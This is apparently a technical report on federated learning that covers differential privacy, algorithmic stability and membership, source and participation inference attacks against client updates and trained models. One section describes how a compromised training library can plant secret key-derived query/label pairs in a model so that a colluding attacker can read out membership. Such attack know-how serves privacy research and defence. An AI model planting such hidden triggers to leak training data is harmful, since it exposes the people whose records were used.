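# Stability, differential privacy and membership leakage in federated learning

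## Federated training, who observes it, and what differential privacy promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phone data such as typed text and photographs, much of which is private.

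The update that a client sends still depends on its data, and sometimes reveals that data directly. Many language models have, for each word, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only when that word occurs in the text. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that the non-zero entries of a phone's update would then reveal which words its owner had recently typed. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, catalogue attacks that extract personal information from updates, so they are too generous when they introduce the basic method by describing updates as free of such information. McMahan and colleagues say more carefully that an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it, and generally contains much less.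 Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how far one person's data can alter the probabilities of anything an observer might see.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the most widely used way to combine the clients' model updates. Suppose m clients hold n examples each, and the model is a vector w of d parameters. Round t runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current model wₜ to the clients.
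2. Each client starts from wₜ and takes K steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data. In one step it picks a small batch b of examples, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ on that batch, and moves the parameters a little way against the gradient: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η is the learning rate.
3. Client i returns its update uᵢ, the difference between its final local model and wₜ.
4. The server adds the average update to the model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (u₁ + … + uₘ)/m.

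After T rounds the server holds the final model. When clients hold different amounts of data, the server weights each update by the client's number of examples. It also usually selects only a random fraction of the clients for each round. Bonawitz and colleagues envision perhaps ten thousand phones out of ten million.

A phone with 500 messages that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes K = 50 local steps. Taking many local steps lets phones communicate less often, which helps because they have slow uplinks and connect irregularly. McMahan and colleagues found that local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent, in which each client computes a single gradient per round. Local steps also make the privacy analysis harder. Each step starts from a point that earlier steps on the same data have shifted, so no simple formula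 connects one message to the update the phone sends.

### What each observer sees

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, sorts possible adversaries by their point of access. The table does the same but splits the server into two cases.

| Observer | What reaches the observer |
|---|---|
| Server, plain FedAvg | Every client's update in every round |
| Server, with secure aggregation | Only the sum of the updates in every round |
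| Participating client | The global model of every round it joins |
| Engineer or analyst | Whatever models the operator releases, possibly from several training runs |
| Outsider | The parameters of the final model, or only its answers |

Any of these parties may be honest but curious, meaning it follows the protocol but studies what it receives, or malicious, in which case it may also tamper with training.

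Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and nothing else. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, suppose two phones use arithmetic modulo 100, have the values 20 and 30, and share a mask of 85. The first phone sends 20 + 85 = 105, which is 5 modulo 100. The second sends 30 − 85 = −55, which is 45 modulo 100. Each number looks random on its own, but the mask cancels when the server adds the two numbers, giving 50.

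When a phone drops out, the masks its partners shared with it no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues have the phones split their secrets into shares and distribute them, so that enough surviving phones can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if an upload is only late, the server could then unmask it when it arrives. The researchers therefore add a second mask to every upload. For any given phone, the survivors release shares of one kind of mask or the other, never both. The design tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones.

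The sum is exact, however, so in the example of the typed words, the server still learns that at least one phone in the group typed the word, though not which one. A server that knows all the uploads but one can find the last by subtraction. A client that joins two consecutive rounds can also subtract one global model from the next to recover the average update, then remove its own contribution.

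### Units of privacy

A privacy guarantee compares what an observer would see under two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one unit of data. The unit can be one record, such as a message (example level), or everything that one client holds (client level). McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) chose the client level for keyboard prediction in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* because one user may contribute many thousands of training examples and type the same sensitive phrase several times.

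In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) call the noise "client-level" because the clients add it. The label can mislead readers about the privacy guarantee, which is at the example level because the neighbouring datasets differ in one sample.

Papers also differ on whether neighbouring datasets are formed by replacing a unit or by adding or removing one. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so it can move a computed result up to twice as far. This report assumes replacement unless otherwise stated.

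Now let M be a randomised procedure, for instance the whole training map, which takes the clients' data and some random choices to a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, changing one unit can make any outcome at most about 1.105 times as likely. The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be small. A procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, so practitioners often set δ below 1/N.

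Differential privacy requires randomness in training. If a deterministic training algorithm depends on its data at all, some pair of neighbouring datasets produces two different models, and an observer who knows that the training set is one of the two can tell which one was used.

For the phone with 500 messages, suppose that training satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0. At the client level, replacing all 500 messages changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. At the example level, that bound applies to replacing a single message. Replacing all 500 one at a time multiplies the factors, giving a bound of e⁵⁰⁰, roughly 10²¹⁷, which is too large to be useful. Even for a door code that appears in only 20 messages, the bound is e²⁰, nearly 500 million. To obtain client-level ε = 1 this way, the designer would need ε = 0.002 per message, and a positive δ would also grow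 in the conversion. McMahan and colleagues judged this conversion impractical in their setting and built the client-level guarantee directly.

### Gaussian noise and the parameter μ

Most private training methods add Gaussian noise to a vector. How much noise they need depends on the vector's sensitivity Δ, the largest Euclidean distance it can move between neighbouring datasets. If m clients send updates of length at most C, replacing one client moves the average by at most 2C/m. For C = 1 and m = 1,000, the client-level sensitivity is therefore 0.002.

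The Gaussian mechanism releases the vector plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. Its natural privacy measure comes from Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, who treat privacy as a statistical test. An observer sees the output and must decide whether D or D′ produced it. The procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if this decision is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a number came from N(0,1) or N(μ,1). Precisely, if the observer's false positive rate is α, the false negative rate is at least

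Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is Δ/σ. The two possible output distributions are Gaussians of the same shape whose centres lie at most Δ apart. They differ only along the line between the centres, so only that coordinate helps to tell them apart. Dividing it by σ gives two unit-variance normals with means at most Δ/σ apart. Dong and colleagues prove the result for a single number, and *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) states the mechanism for vectors. The guarantee does not depend on the dimension d, although the total length of the noise grows with d.

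Membership inference means using a model or its updates to decide whether a given record or client was in the training data. This is a case of the test above, so μ limits the success of every such attack. The limits below come from the formula, and the last column gives the assessments of Dong and colleagues.

| μ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives | Verdict |
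|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 21.7% | Reasonably private |
| 1 | 9.2% | 38.9% | Borderline |
| 3 | 75.0% | 95.7% | Basically not private |
| 6 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Almost nothing promised |

A single μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1 the curve contains both ε = 1 with δ ≈ 0.13 and ε ≈ 4.4 with δ ≈ 10⁻⁵. Both pairs describe the same protection, and quoting only one loses information. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) computes the exact limits on membership inference for a published run of DP-SGD, the standard private form of stochastic gradient descent. At 10% false positives, no attack could exceed a true positive rate of 61%, but the best bound that follows from the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%. The paper also shows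 that ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so ranking systems by ε alone can put them in the wrong order. Its case for reporting μ instead is strong for algorithms built on Gaussian noise but weaker for others. On the Laplace mechanism, which uses a different noise distribution, μ fits slightly worse than ε does.

### Many rounds and later processing

Training releases something in every round, so the privacy losses accumulate. Dong and colleagues prove that releases with parameters μ₁, …, μ_T together satisfy μ-GDP with μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). For T equal releases, the total is μ√T. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem because the T noisy vectors form one long Gaussian vector, and the distance between its two possible centres is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the individual vectors. The result still holds when each release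 depends on earlier ones, as in federated training, where every round starts from the previous model.

A per-round μ of 0.1 thus becomes 1 after 100 rounds and 3 after 900. Keeping the total at μ = 1 over 10,000 rounds requires μ = 0.01 per round, or noise a hundred times the sensitivity. The guarantee weakens faster with the number of records than with the number of rounds, since μ for one record becomes kμ for k records. The noise in different rounds is independent and partly hides the repeated signal, whereas k changed records can all shift a single release in the same direction.

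Processing an output further cannot weaken its privacy guarantee unless the processing uses the private data again. If the noisy averages of all T rounds together satisfy μ-GDP, so do the final model, a compressed copy of it and every output computed from it without the private data. Another round of training on the phones is a new release and adds to the total privacy loss.

Because of this rule, where noise is added matters as much as how much is added. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee against an outside party who sees only aggregates from one against an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's upload. If clients add noise before they upload, the server's averaging is further processing, so the protection against the server extends to everyone else. If the server adds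 noise after averaging, outsiders are protected, but not against the server itself, which has already received the raw updates.

The guarantee for a single upload can be much weaker than the guarantee for the sum. Suppose 10,000 clients each add independent noise of standard deviation σ to an upload of sensitivity Δ. Against a server that reads one upload, the guarantee is μ = Δ/σ. In the sum, one client's influence is still at most Δ, but the noise has standard deviation σ√10,000 = 100σ, so μ is a hundred times smaller. If the clients choose σ to give μ = 1 for the sum, each separate upload has μ = 100, and its noise gives it practically no protection. Privacy from the server then depends on secure aggregation to hide the individual uploads. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats the combination of client noise and secure aggregation as a form of distributed differential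 privacy, a compromise between trusting the server with the raw updates and having every client add enough noise to protect its upload alone.

All these calculations start from Δ. It takes one line of arithmetic to compute for an average of vectors of limited length, but it is harder to compute for the whole training map. One altered message changes a phone's gradients and therefore its update, which changes the next global model and so every other client's starting point. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the movement within a round into a part due to different data and a part due to different starting models. Stability measures how far the trained model moves when one unit of data changes. What an observer learns from that movement also depends on the noise that masks it and on which updates and models the observer sees.

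## When a stable training algorithm is private and when it is not

Statisticians began studying the stability of learning algorithms in the 1970s, decades before differential privacy, to predict how a model would perform on new data. A model that depends only weakly on each training example cannot fit much of the noise in its sample. Differential privacy also limits dependence on each example, and it implies stability. But stability does not guarantee privacy, because a stable algorithm can still reveal its training data exactly.

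### Three kinds of stability

Let D be a dataset of N examples, and let D′ be the same dataset with one example xᵢ replaced by x′. The training map M turns D into a model M(D), and ℓ(w; x) is the loss of model w on example x.

Uniform stability comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Training is β-uniformly stable if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every test example x,

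|E ℓ(M(D); x) − E ℓ(M(D′); x)| ≤ β,

where E averages over the random choices in training. The original definition covers deterministic algorithms and removes an example instead of replacing it, so a replacement can change the loss by up to twice the original β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

On-average-replace-one stability is a weaker condition, which Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, use to study leakage. It asks how much the loss on a training example rises, on average, when a fresh example takes its place in training:

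E[ℓ(M(D′); xᵢ) − ℓ(M(D); xᵢ)] ≤ β.

Here E also averages over the choice of i and over random draws of D and x′ from the population, so unusual datasets and test inputs contribute little to the average.

Parameter stability limits how much the model itself can change. It requires ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ ≤ Δ for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ when both training runs use the same random choices. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) defines this condition and notes that it is the same as sensitivity.

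If the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, then parameter stability Δ implies uniform stability LΔ. Uniform stability implies on-average stability at the same rate, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Differential privacy restricts the whole distribution of trained models, so it does not fit neatly into this order. It does not imply parameter stability. For example, a procedure might choose between two very different models with probability 50% each, and changing one record might shift those probabilities to 51% and 49%. This procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 0.02, however far apart the two models are.

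### Differential privacy limits the change in loss

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B, and training satisfies ε-differential privacy. Fix a test example x and a threshold t. The models whose loss on x exceeds t form a set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to that set:

Pr[ℓ(M(D); x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ℓ(M(D′); x) > t].

The expected value of a quantity between 0 and B is the integral, from t = 0 to t = B, of the probability that it exceeds t. Integrating both sides gives

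E ℓ(M(D); x) ≤ e^ε · E ℓ(M(D′); x).

The loss under D therefore exceeds the loss under D′ by at most (e^ε − 1) · E ℓ(M(D′); x) ≤ (e^ε − 1)B. Swapping D and D′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so training is uniformly stable with β = (e^ε − 1)B, as Wu and colleagues show. If δ is positive, β increases by δB.

The proof uses only the range of the loss, so the same limit holds for any bounded score computed from the model, including an attacker's guess, scored 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member". Yeom and colleagues prove a corresponding upper bound of e^ε − 1 on membership advantage, which is the attacker's true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

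For ε = 0.1, the bound on the change in expected loss is 0.105B. For ε = 1 it is 1.72B, which is useless because a loss between 0 and B cannot change by more than B. Gaussian differential privacy gives a more informative bound. Gomez and colleagues use the fact that under μ-GDP the probability of any event changes by at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, so the expected loss changes by at most B times that number. This is 0.38B for μ = 1 and 0.04B for μ = 0.1.

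Stability also limits overfitting. The generalisation gap is a model's average loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training examples. Before training, a new example and a training example are interchangeable draws from the same population. Bousquet and Elisseeff use this symmetry to show that the expected gap equals the average rise in an example's loss when it leaves the training set, which is the quantity that on-average stability bounds. With ε = 0.1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most 0.105.

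This result is weak by the standards of learning theory because, for a fixed ε, the bound does not shrink as N grows. It also covers only the expected gap. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) restates the classical high-probability bound, which is proportional to (β + 1/N)√N up to a logarithmic factor. That bound is not useful once β reaches 1/√N. For N = 1,000 this threshold is about 0.03, so a β of 0.105 is too large.

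### Stable algorithms that reveal their data

Suppose that 1,000 people each hold one bit and the trained model is the exact average of the bits. This is a very simple case of ordinary training, because the average is the value of w that minimises the mean of the squared losses ½(w − x)². Replacing one person's bit changes the average and the loss on any bit by at most 0.001 each. The algorithm satisfies all three kinds of stability with constants of 1/N.

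Suppose an attacker knows that 612 of the other 999 bits are ones. If the published average is 0.612, the last bit is 0, and if it is 0.613, the last bit is 1. Publishing the exact average is therefore not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because an output that is certain under one dataset is impossible under the other. The attacker needs only the total of the other 999 bits, not their individual values. An organisation reveals that total if it publishes the average before and after one person joins.

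Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, can leak even more directly, although Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that they are uniformly stable. The nonlinear version classifies a new input by adding up its weighted similarities to particular training examples. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that this classifier reveals training data because it contains those examples.

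Adding a small amount of noise would protect the average of the bits, but this does not work for every uniformly stable algorithm. Wu and colleagues consider a constant loss, which gives every model the same score. Any training algorithm is then uniformly stable with β = 0, even one that outputs a very different model whenever a certain person's record is present. The models trained with and without that record can be arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed amount of noise is enough to hide the difference. Neural networks provide a less artificial example, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged. A training algorithm could therefore encode someone's presence in the order of the units without affecting the loss on any input.

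A stable algorithm can leak data even if it is randomized. The procedure that publishes one of N records at random is again an example. When one record changes, the expected value of any loss between 0 and B changes by at most B/N. The procedure is therefore stable in Bousquet and Elisseeff's sense, yet it always makes one person's record public. It is also (0, 1/N)-differentially private, but it does not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ, because an attacker who sees a distinctive record can identify its owner with no false positives. Gomez and colleagues prove more generally that for any ε and any positive δ, some (ε, δ)-private mechanism does not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ.

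### A stable learner altered to reveal membership

Theorem 4 of Yeom and colleagues shows that someone who controls the training software can alter a stable learning algorithm so that its models reveal membership almost perfectly to an attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers. The altered algorithm is nearly as stable as the original.

The attacker and the training software share r random keys. Each key j defines two pseudorandom functions. Fⱼ turns an input into another input that looks random, and Gⱼ turns an input into a label that looks random. The altered learner trains the honest model and then wraps it in a rule:

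1. When an input arrives, the altered model checks whether it equals Fⱼ(v) for some training input v and some key j.
2. If it does, the model answers with the label that Gⱼ assigns to the arriving input.
3. Otherwise the model gives its honest answer.

To find out whether v was in the training set, the attacker submits F₁(v), …, F_r(v) and compares the answers with the labels from the functions Gⱼ. If v was in the training set, all r answers match. Otherwise, the answers come from the honest model, and all r match only by chance.

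The theorem assumes that the honest learner is on-average stable with rate β, that the loss is at most B, and that each input in the population has only one possible label. Inputs are strings of p bits and labels are strings of q bits. Let ρ be the probability that a fresh draw from the population is already in the training set, which is usually tiny. Then the altered learner is on-average stable with rate at most

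β + rNB/2^p + ρ,

and the attacker's membership advantage is

1 − ρ − 2^(−qr).

The term rNB/2^p accounts for the chance that an ordinary test input coincides with one of the rN secret queries, multiplied by the largest possible loss. The term 2^(−qr) is the chance that a non-member passes all r checks. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, p is 6,272, so the reduction in stability is practically zero. With ten labels and three keys, a non-member has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

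Stability hardly changes because the definition averages over ordinary examples, and the altered answers appear only at inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data. Uniform stability covers every possible input, so the altered learner generally violates it, but it does not prevent this kind of leak. A model with numerical outputs could carry the same signal in the ninth decimal place, changing a typical loss by only about a billionth.

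The proof allows the altered model to take any form, including a lookup table attached to the honest model. But in their experiments, Yeom and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional network and added three secret input-label pairs to the training data for each real image. Large enough networks memorised these pairs. The attacker's advantage reached at least 0.9 on all three image datasets, and the networks' accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The attack worked almost equally well on handwritten digits, where large networks had a generalisation gap below 0.02, and on the harder CIFAR-100 images, where the gap was at least 0.8.

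This attack shows that a small generalisation gap cannot guarantee protection against every attack. It requires sabotage, for example by the supplier of a machine-learning library, so it does not show that honest training leaks in the same way. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) write in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* that Yeom and colleagues showed that high attack advantage implies instability, but Theorem 4 contradicts that implication.

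Sebag and colleagues' own theorem is narrower, covering only attackers who compute a score closely tied to the loss and say "member" when the score falls below a threshold. If training is β-uniformly stable, these attackers' advantage is at most 2QSβ, where S limits how fast the score changes with the loss and Q is the highest value of the score's probability density. The theorem does not cover the colluding attacker because the secret queries are different inputs from the example being tested.

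### Adding noise to a stable model

Adding noise to the output of a parameter-stable algorithm can give differential privacy. This method, called output perturbation, trains the model as usual and releases M(D) plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

This is the Gaussian mechanism applied to the trained model, whose sensitivity is Δ, so the release satisfies μ-GDP with μ = Δ/σ. If training is also random, the argument applies separately to each outcome of the random choices, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows those choices.

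For the average of 1,000 bits, one per person, Δ is 0.001, so noise with σ = 0.001 gives μ = 1. If the people are a random sample, the average already has a standard error of up to 0.016, so the added noise makes little difference to its accuracy.

For a trained model, the designer needs a value of Δ that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Such a value exists when the training objective is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Let F be the average loss over D, possibly with a penalty on large parameters that does not depend on the data, and let F′ be the same objective for D′. Let w and w′ be their minimisers. Strong convexity gives

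λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)) · (w − w′).

Since w minimises F, ∇F(w) is zero. The right-hand side is then at most ‖∇F(w′)‖ · ‖w − w′‖, and dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w′)‖/λ.

Since ∇F′(w′) is also zero, ∇F(w′) equals ∇F(w′) − ∇F′(w′). The two objectives differ in one example out of N, so everything else cancels, leaving

∇F(w′) = (∇ℓ(w′; xᵢ) − ∇ℓ(w′; x′))/N.

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, each of these two gradients has length at most L. The difference divided by N has length at most 2L/N, and therefore

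Δ ≤ 2L/(λN).

Replacing one example changes the slope of the objective by at most 2L/N, and the curvature λ determines how far that change moves the minimum. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the case L = 1 for differentiable losses. Wu and colleagues do not require differentiability, but their bound of 4L/(λN) is twice as large as necessary.

The bound cannot be improved in general. For the loss −Lxw, with x equal to 1 or −1 and a penalty of (λ/2)w², the minimiser is L/λ times the average of the x values, and flipping one of them moves it by exactly 2L/(λN). *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) also gives quadratic losses whose true sensitivity is smaller than the general bound. In such cases, calculating the sensitivity directly reduces the noise needed.

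With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the sensitivity is at most 2/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.02 in each coordinate then gives μ = 1. In a model with 100 parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so it changes the loss on any example by at most about 0.2. With 10,000 parameters, the typical length is 2. To reach μ = 0.5, the designer can double either the noise or the number of examples.

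The noise in this calculation protects one example. If the 1,000 examples belong to 100 clients with 10 each, replacing a whole client can change the objective's gradient by up to 2L/100. The client-level sensitivity is then 0.2, and μ = 1 requires ten times as much noise.

The derivation also assumes that training finds the exact minimiser. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2020) shows how to allow for training that stops early. If the result is always within distance c of the minimiser, the sensitivity grows by at most 2c. With c = 0.001, it rises from 0.02 to at most 0.022. For λ = 0.1, an optimiser can guarantee that distance by bringing the objective within 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its minimum. Federated averaging does not generally reach the minimiser of the pooled loss, so its sensitivity over many rounds needs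 a separate analysis.

Strong convexity also gives a partial converse. Watson and colleagues prove that if exact minimisation is β-uniformly stable and the loss is λ-strongly convex, the parameters move by at most √(2β/λ). This holds because the average loss of w′ on D is at most β above the minimum, and strong convexity makes that excess at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². Strong convexity excludes the constant loss, which has no curvature. However, calibrating noise to this bound can add much more than necessary. In the example above, β = LΔ = 0.02 gives a bound of 0.63 on the movement, about 32 times the direct bound of 0.02.

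Output perturbation can work well for small convex models. Wu and colleagues used it for linear regression that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patients' medical and genetic data. Their models were accurate at ε = 0.1, whereas earlier work with a different private method had found accuracy unacceptable even at ε = 5. They chose λ without looking at the data. If the designer instead tunes λ on private records, the choice can reveal information about those records, so the total privacy loss has to include the loss from tuning.

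### Why the bound does not carry over to deep networks

The derivation requires positive curvature everywhere, but the loss of a deep network does not have it. That loss can have many separate minima, and replacing one training example may lead training to a different one.

A model with a single parameter w shows the problem. Let each example x be 1 or −1, with loss (w² − 1)² + xw. The average loss has two local minima, near w = −1 and w = 1, and the average of the examples determines which is lower. With 1,001 examples split 501 to 500, replacing one can reverse the majority. The minimiser then moves by about 2, and gradient descent from w = 0 also ends up at the opposite minimum. More data does not help, because a near-tie is possible for every odd number of examples.

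A penalty (λ/2)w² restores strong convexity here only if λ exceeds 4, the size of the downward curvature at w = 0. But a penalty that strong replaces both valleys with a single minimum near zero, whichever side had the majority.

A designer can always force some bound on a deep network by restricting its parameters to a ball of radius R, so that no two trained models are more than 2R apart. For μ = 1, this requires noise with σ = 2R in every coordinate. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector would have a length of about 2,000R, while the trained parameters have a length of at most R. The designer still lacks a bound that is known before training and small enough for the noise to leave a useful model.

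Retraining the network with one record replaced measures the movement for only one pair of datasets, so it does not supply that bound either. Δ must cover all pairs, including near-ties that the experiment never encounters. Fitting the noise to the measured movement is also a problem because the amount of noise then depends on the private data. Private training of deep networks therefore usually limits each example's or client's contribution during training and adds noise at every step.

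## How membership leaks from client updates and trained models

A model trained without added noise usually fits its training examples better than new ones, and an attacker can use the difference to work out whose data is in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

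### The membership experiment

Yeom and colleagues define membership inference through a game with three steps.

1. A trainer draws a dataset D of N examples independently from a population and trains a model on it.
2. A fair coin decides whether the challenge z is a random example from D (a member) or a fresh draw from the population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives z and the model, knows N and the population's distribution, and guesses how the coin fell.

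In this game, membership advantage is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct guess. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and guessing correctly 55% of the time gives an advantage of 0.10. Both kinds of challenge z have the same distribution, so any advantage has to come from the model.

An attack's advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, does not show how its mistakes are distributed. An attack with a true positive rate of 11% and a false positive rate of 1% has an advantage of 0.10, and so does one with rates of 60% and 50%. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the first attack is right 10% of the time when it labels a candidate a member, and the second only 1.2% of the time. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) objects to advantage because it presumes that members and non-members are equally common. Many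 researchers now report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, which shows whether an attack can identify any members with confidence.

### A generalisation gap is enough for an attack

Theorem 2 of Yeom and colleagues turns overfitting directly into leakage. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B. The attacker computes the model's loss on z, guesses "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, and otherwise guesses "member". The two rates are then

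true positive rate = 1 − E[ℓ | z is a member]/B,

false positive rate = 1 − E[ℓ | z is a non-member]/B.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage = (E[ℓ | z is a non-member] − E[ℓ | z is a member])/B.

The bracketed term is the expected generalisation gap, so the advantage is exactly that gap divided by B. On-average stability bounds the same gap, so on-average instability translates directly into advantage for this attacker.

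For a classifier, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so B = 1. Suppose the model has a training error of 2% and a test error of 12%, and the attacker says "member" whenever the model classifies z correctly. The true positive rate is 98%, the false positive rate is 88%, and the advantage is 0.10. The attacker labels almost every example a member, and with equal numbers of members and non-members, only 53% of those labels are correct.

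An attacker who knows more about the errors can do better. Yeom and colleagues analyse regression models whose errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the errors on new examples is twice that on training examples, an attacker who knows both values achieves an advantage of 0.32. Publishers often report one standard error with a model. An attacker who knows only the training value, and guesses "member" when the error on z is smaller than that value, still achieves 0.30.

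A large gap is thus sufficient for leakage, but leakage can also occur without one, because the gap compares only averages. For example, a model could have a loss of exactly 0.1 on every training example, and a loss on new examples that is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. Both averages are 0.1, so the gap is zero, but anyone who can see the loss can perfectly separate members from non-members. The sabotaged learner in the previous section also leaks without a large gap, through secret inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data.

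### Records, clients and sources

In federated learning, an attacker may try to infer whether a record was in the training data, which client held it, or whether a particular client took part in training. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Learning that a patient's record was in the training data would reveal that the patient had a test. Source inference identifies which hospital held the record, which could expose the patient to discrimination if that hospital is in a high-risk region. Inferring client participation means determining whether a given hospital helped train the model at all.

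The server normally knows which clients it contacted, so participation is mainly a secret from outsiders. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with motion sensors in vehicles, distinguishes between hiding participation and stopping the server from linking an update to a known participant.

Hu and colleagues study an attacker who knows that a record is in the training data and tries to find which client owns it. They prove that the most likely owner is the client whose local model has the smallest loss on the record. In their experiments, a server that received the clients' model parameters identified the right client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Success depended on how much the local models overfitted, which depended mainly on how much the clients' data differed. An ordinary client can't easily do the same because it sees only the global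 model.

The unit of privacy determines which of these questions a guarantee covers. An example-level guarantee limits inference about record membership. For source inference, the example-level μ doubles because moving a record from one client to another changes both clients' data. Protecting participation requires a client-level guarantee. That guarantee is weaker for a patient with records at three hospitals, a case that *Res-MIA* (2026) describes as subject-level inference. If each hospital is one client, the client-level μ triples for that patient.

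### What federated training adds for the attacker

The server in plain FedAvg sees each client's update separately, so it can learn much more about membership than an outsider who sees only the finished model, which combines the influence of all clients' data. Suppose a client takes a single gradient step on all its n examples. Its update is −(η/n) times the sum of their gradients, where η is the learning rate. If z is one of these examples, the sum includes its gradient, which shifts the update slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on z.

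Averaging updates from many phones makes a member harder to detect, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that all examples have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between an update computed from n examples and the negative gradient of a member is then 1/√n. This is 0.045 for a phone with 500 examples and 0.0014 for the average over 1,000 such phones, which contains 500,000 gradients. In a model with a million parameters, a random direction typically gives a cosine of about 0.001. The member's cosine is therefore about 45 times the random value in the phone's own update, but only about 1.4 times in the average. The contrast is weaker in practice because similar images have gradients that point in similar directions.

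Attackers can also infer membership from a record's loss. A client with little data can fit it closely in a few local passes, so its local model has a lower loss on the client's records than on other people's. The server receives that model before averaging reduces this difference.

Training also lasts many rounds, and the same record usually contributes to many of them. If the noise in each round were independent, averaging a signal over T rounds would reduce the noise by a factor of √T. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) divides attacks into those that use updates and those that use trends over training. In an experiment in *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the difference in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds. An attacker who saved earlier models can use them even if the final model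 leaks little.

To test whether a target client holds a particular record, the server can use the other clients as a comparison group. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *FedMIA* that when clients hold disjoint data, nearly all the updates in a round come from clients that do not have the record. The server uses these updates to estimate how a non-member's signal is distributed, then measures how extreme the target client's signal is and averages the results over the rounds. It needs no similar data of its own and follows the protocol throughout.

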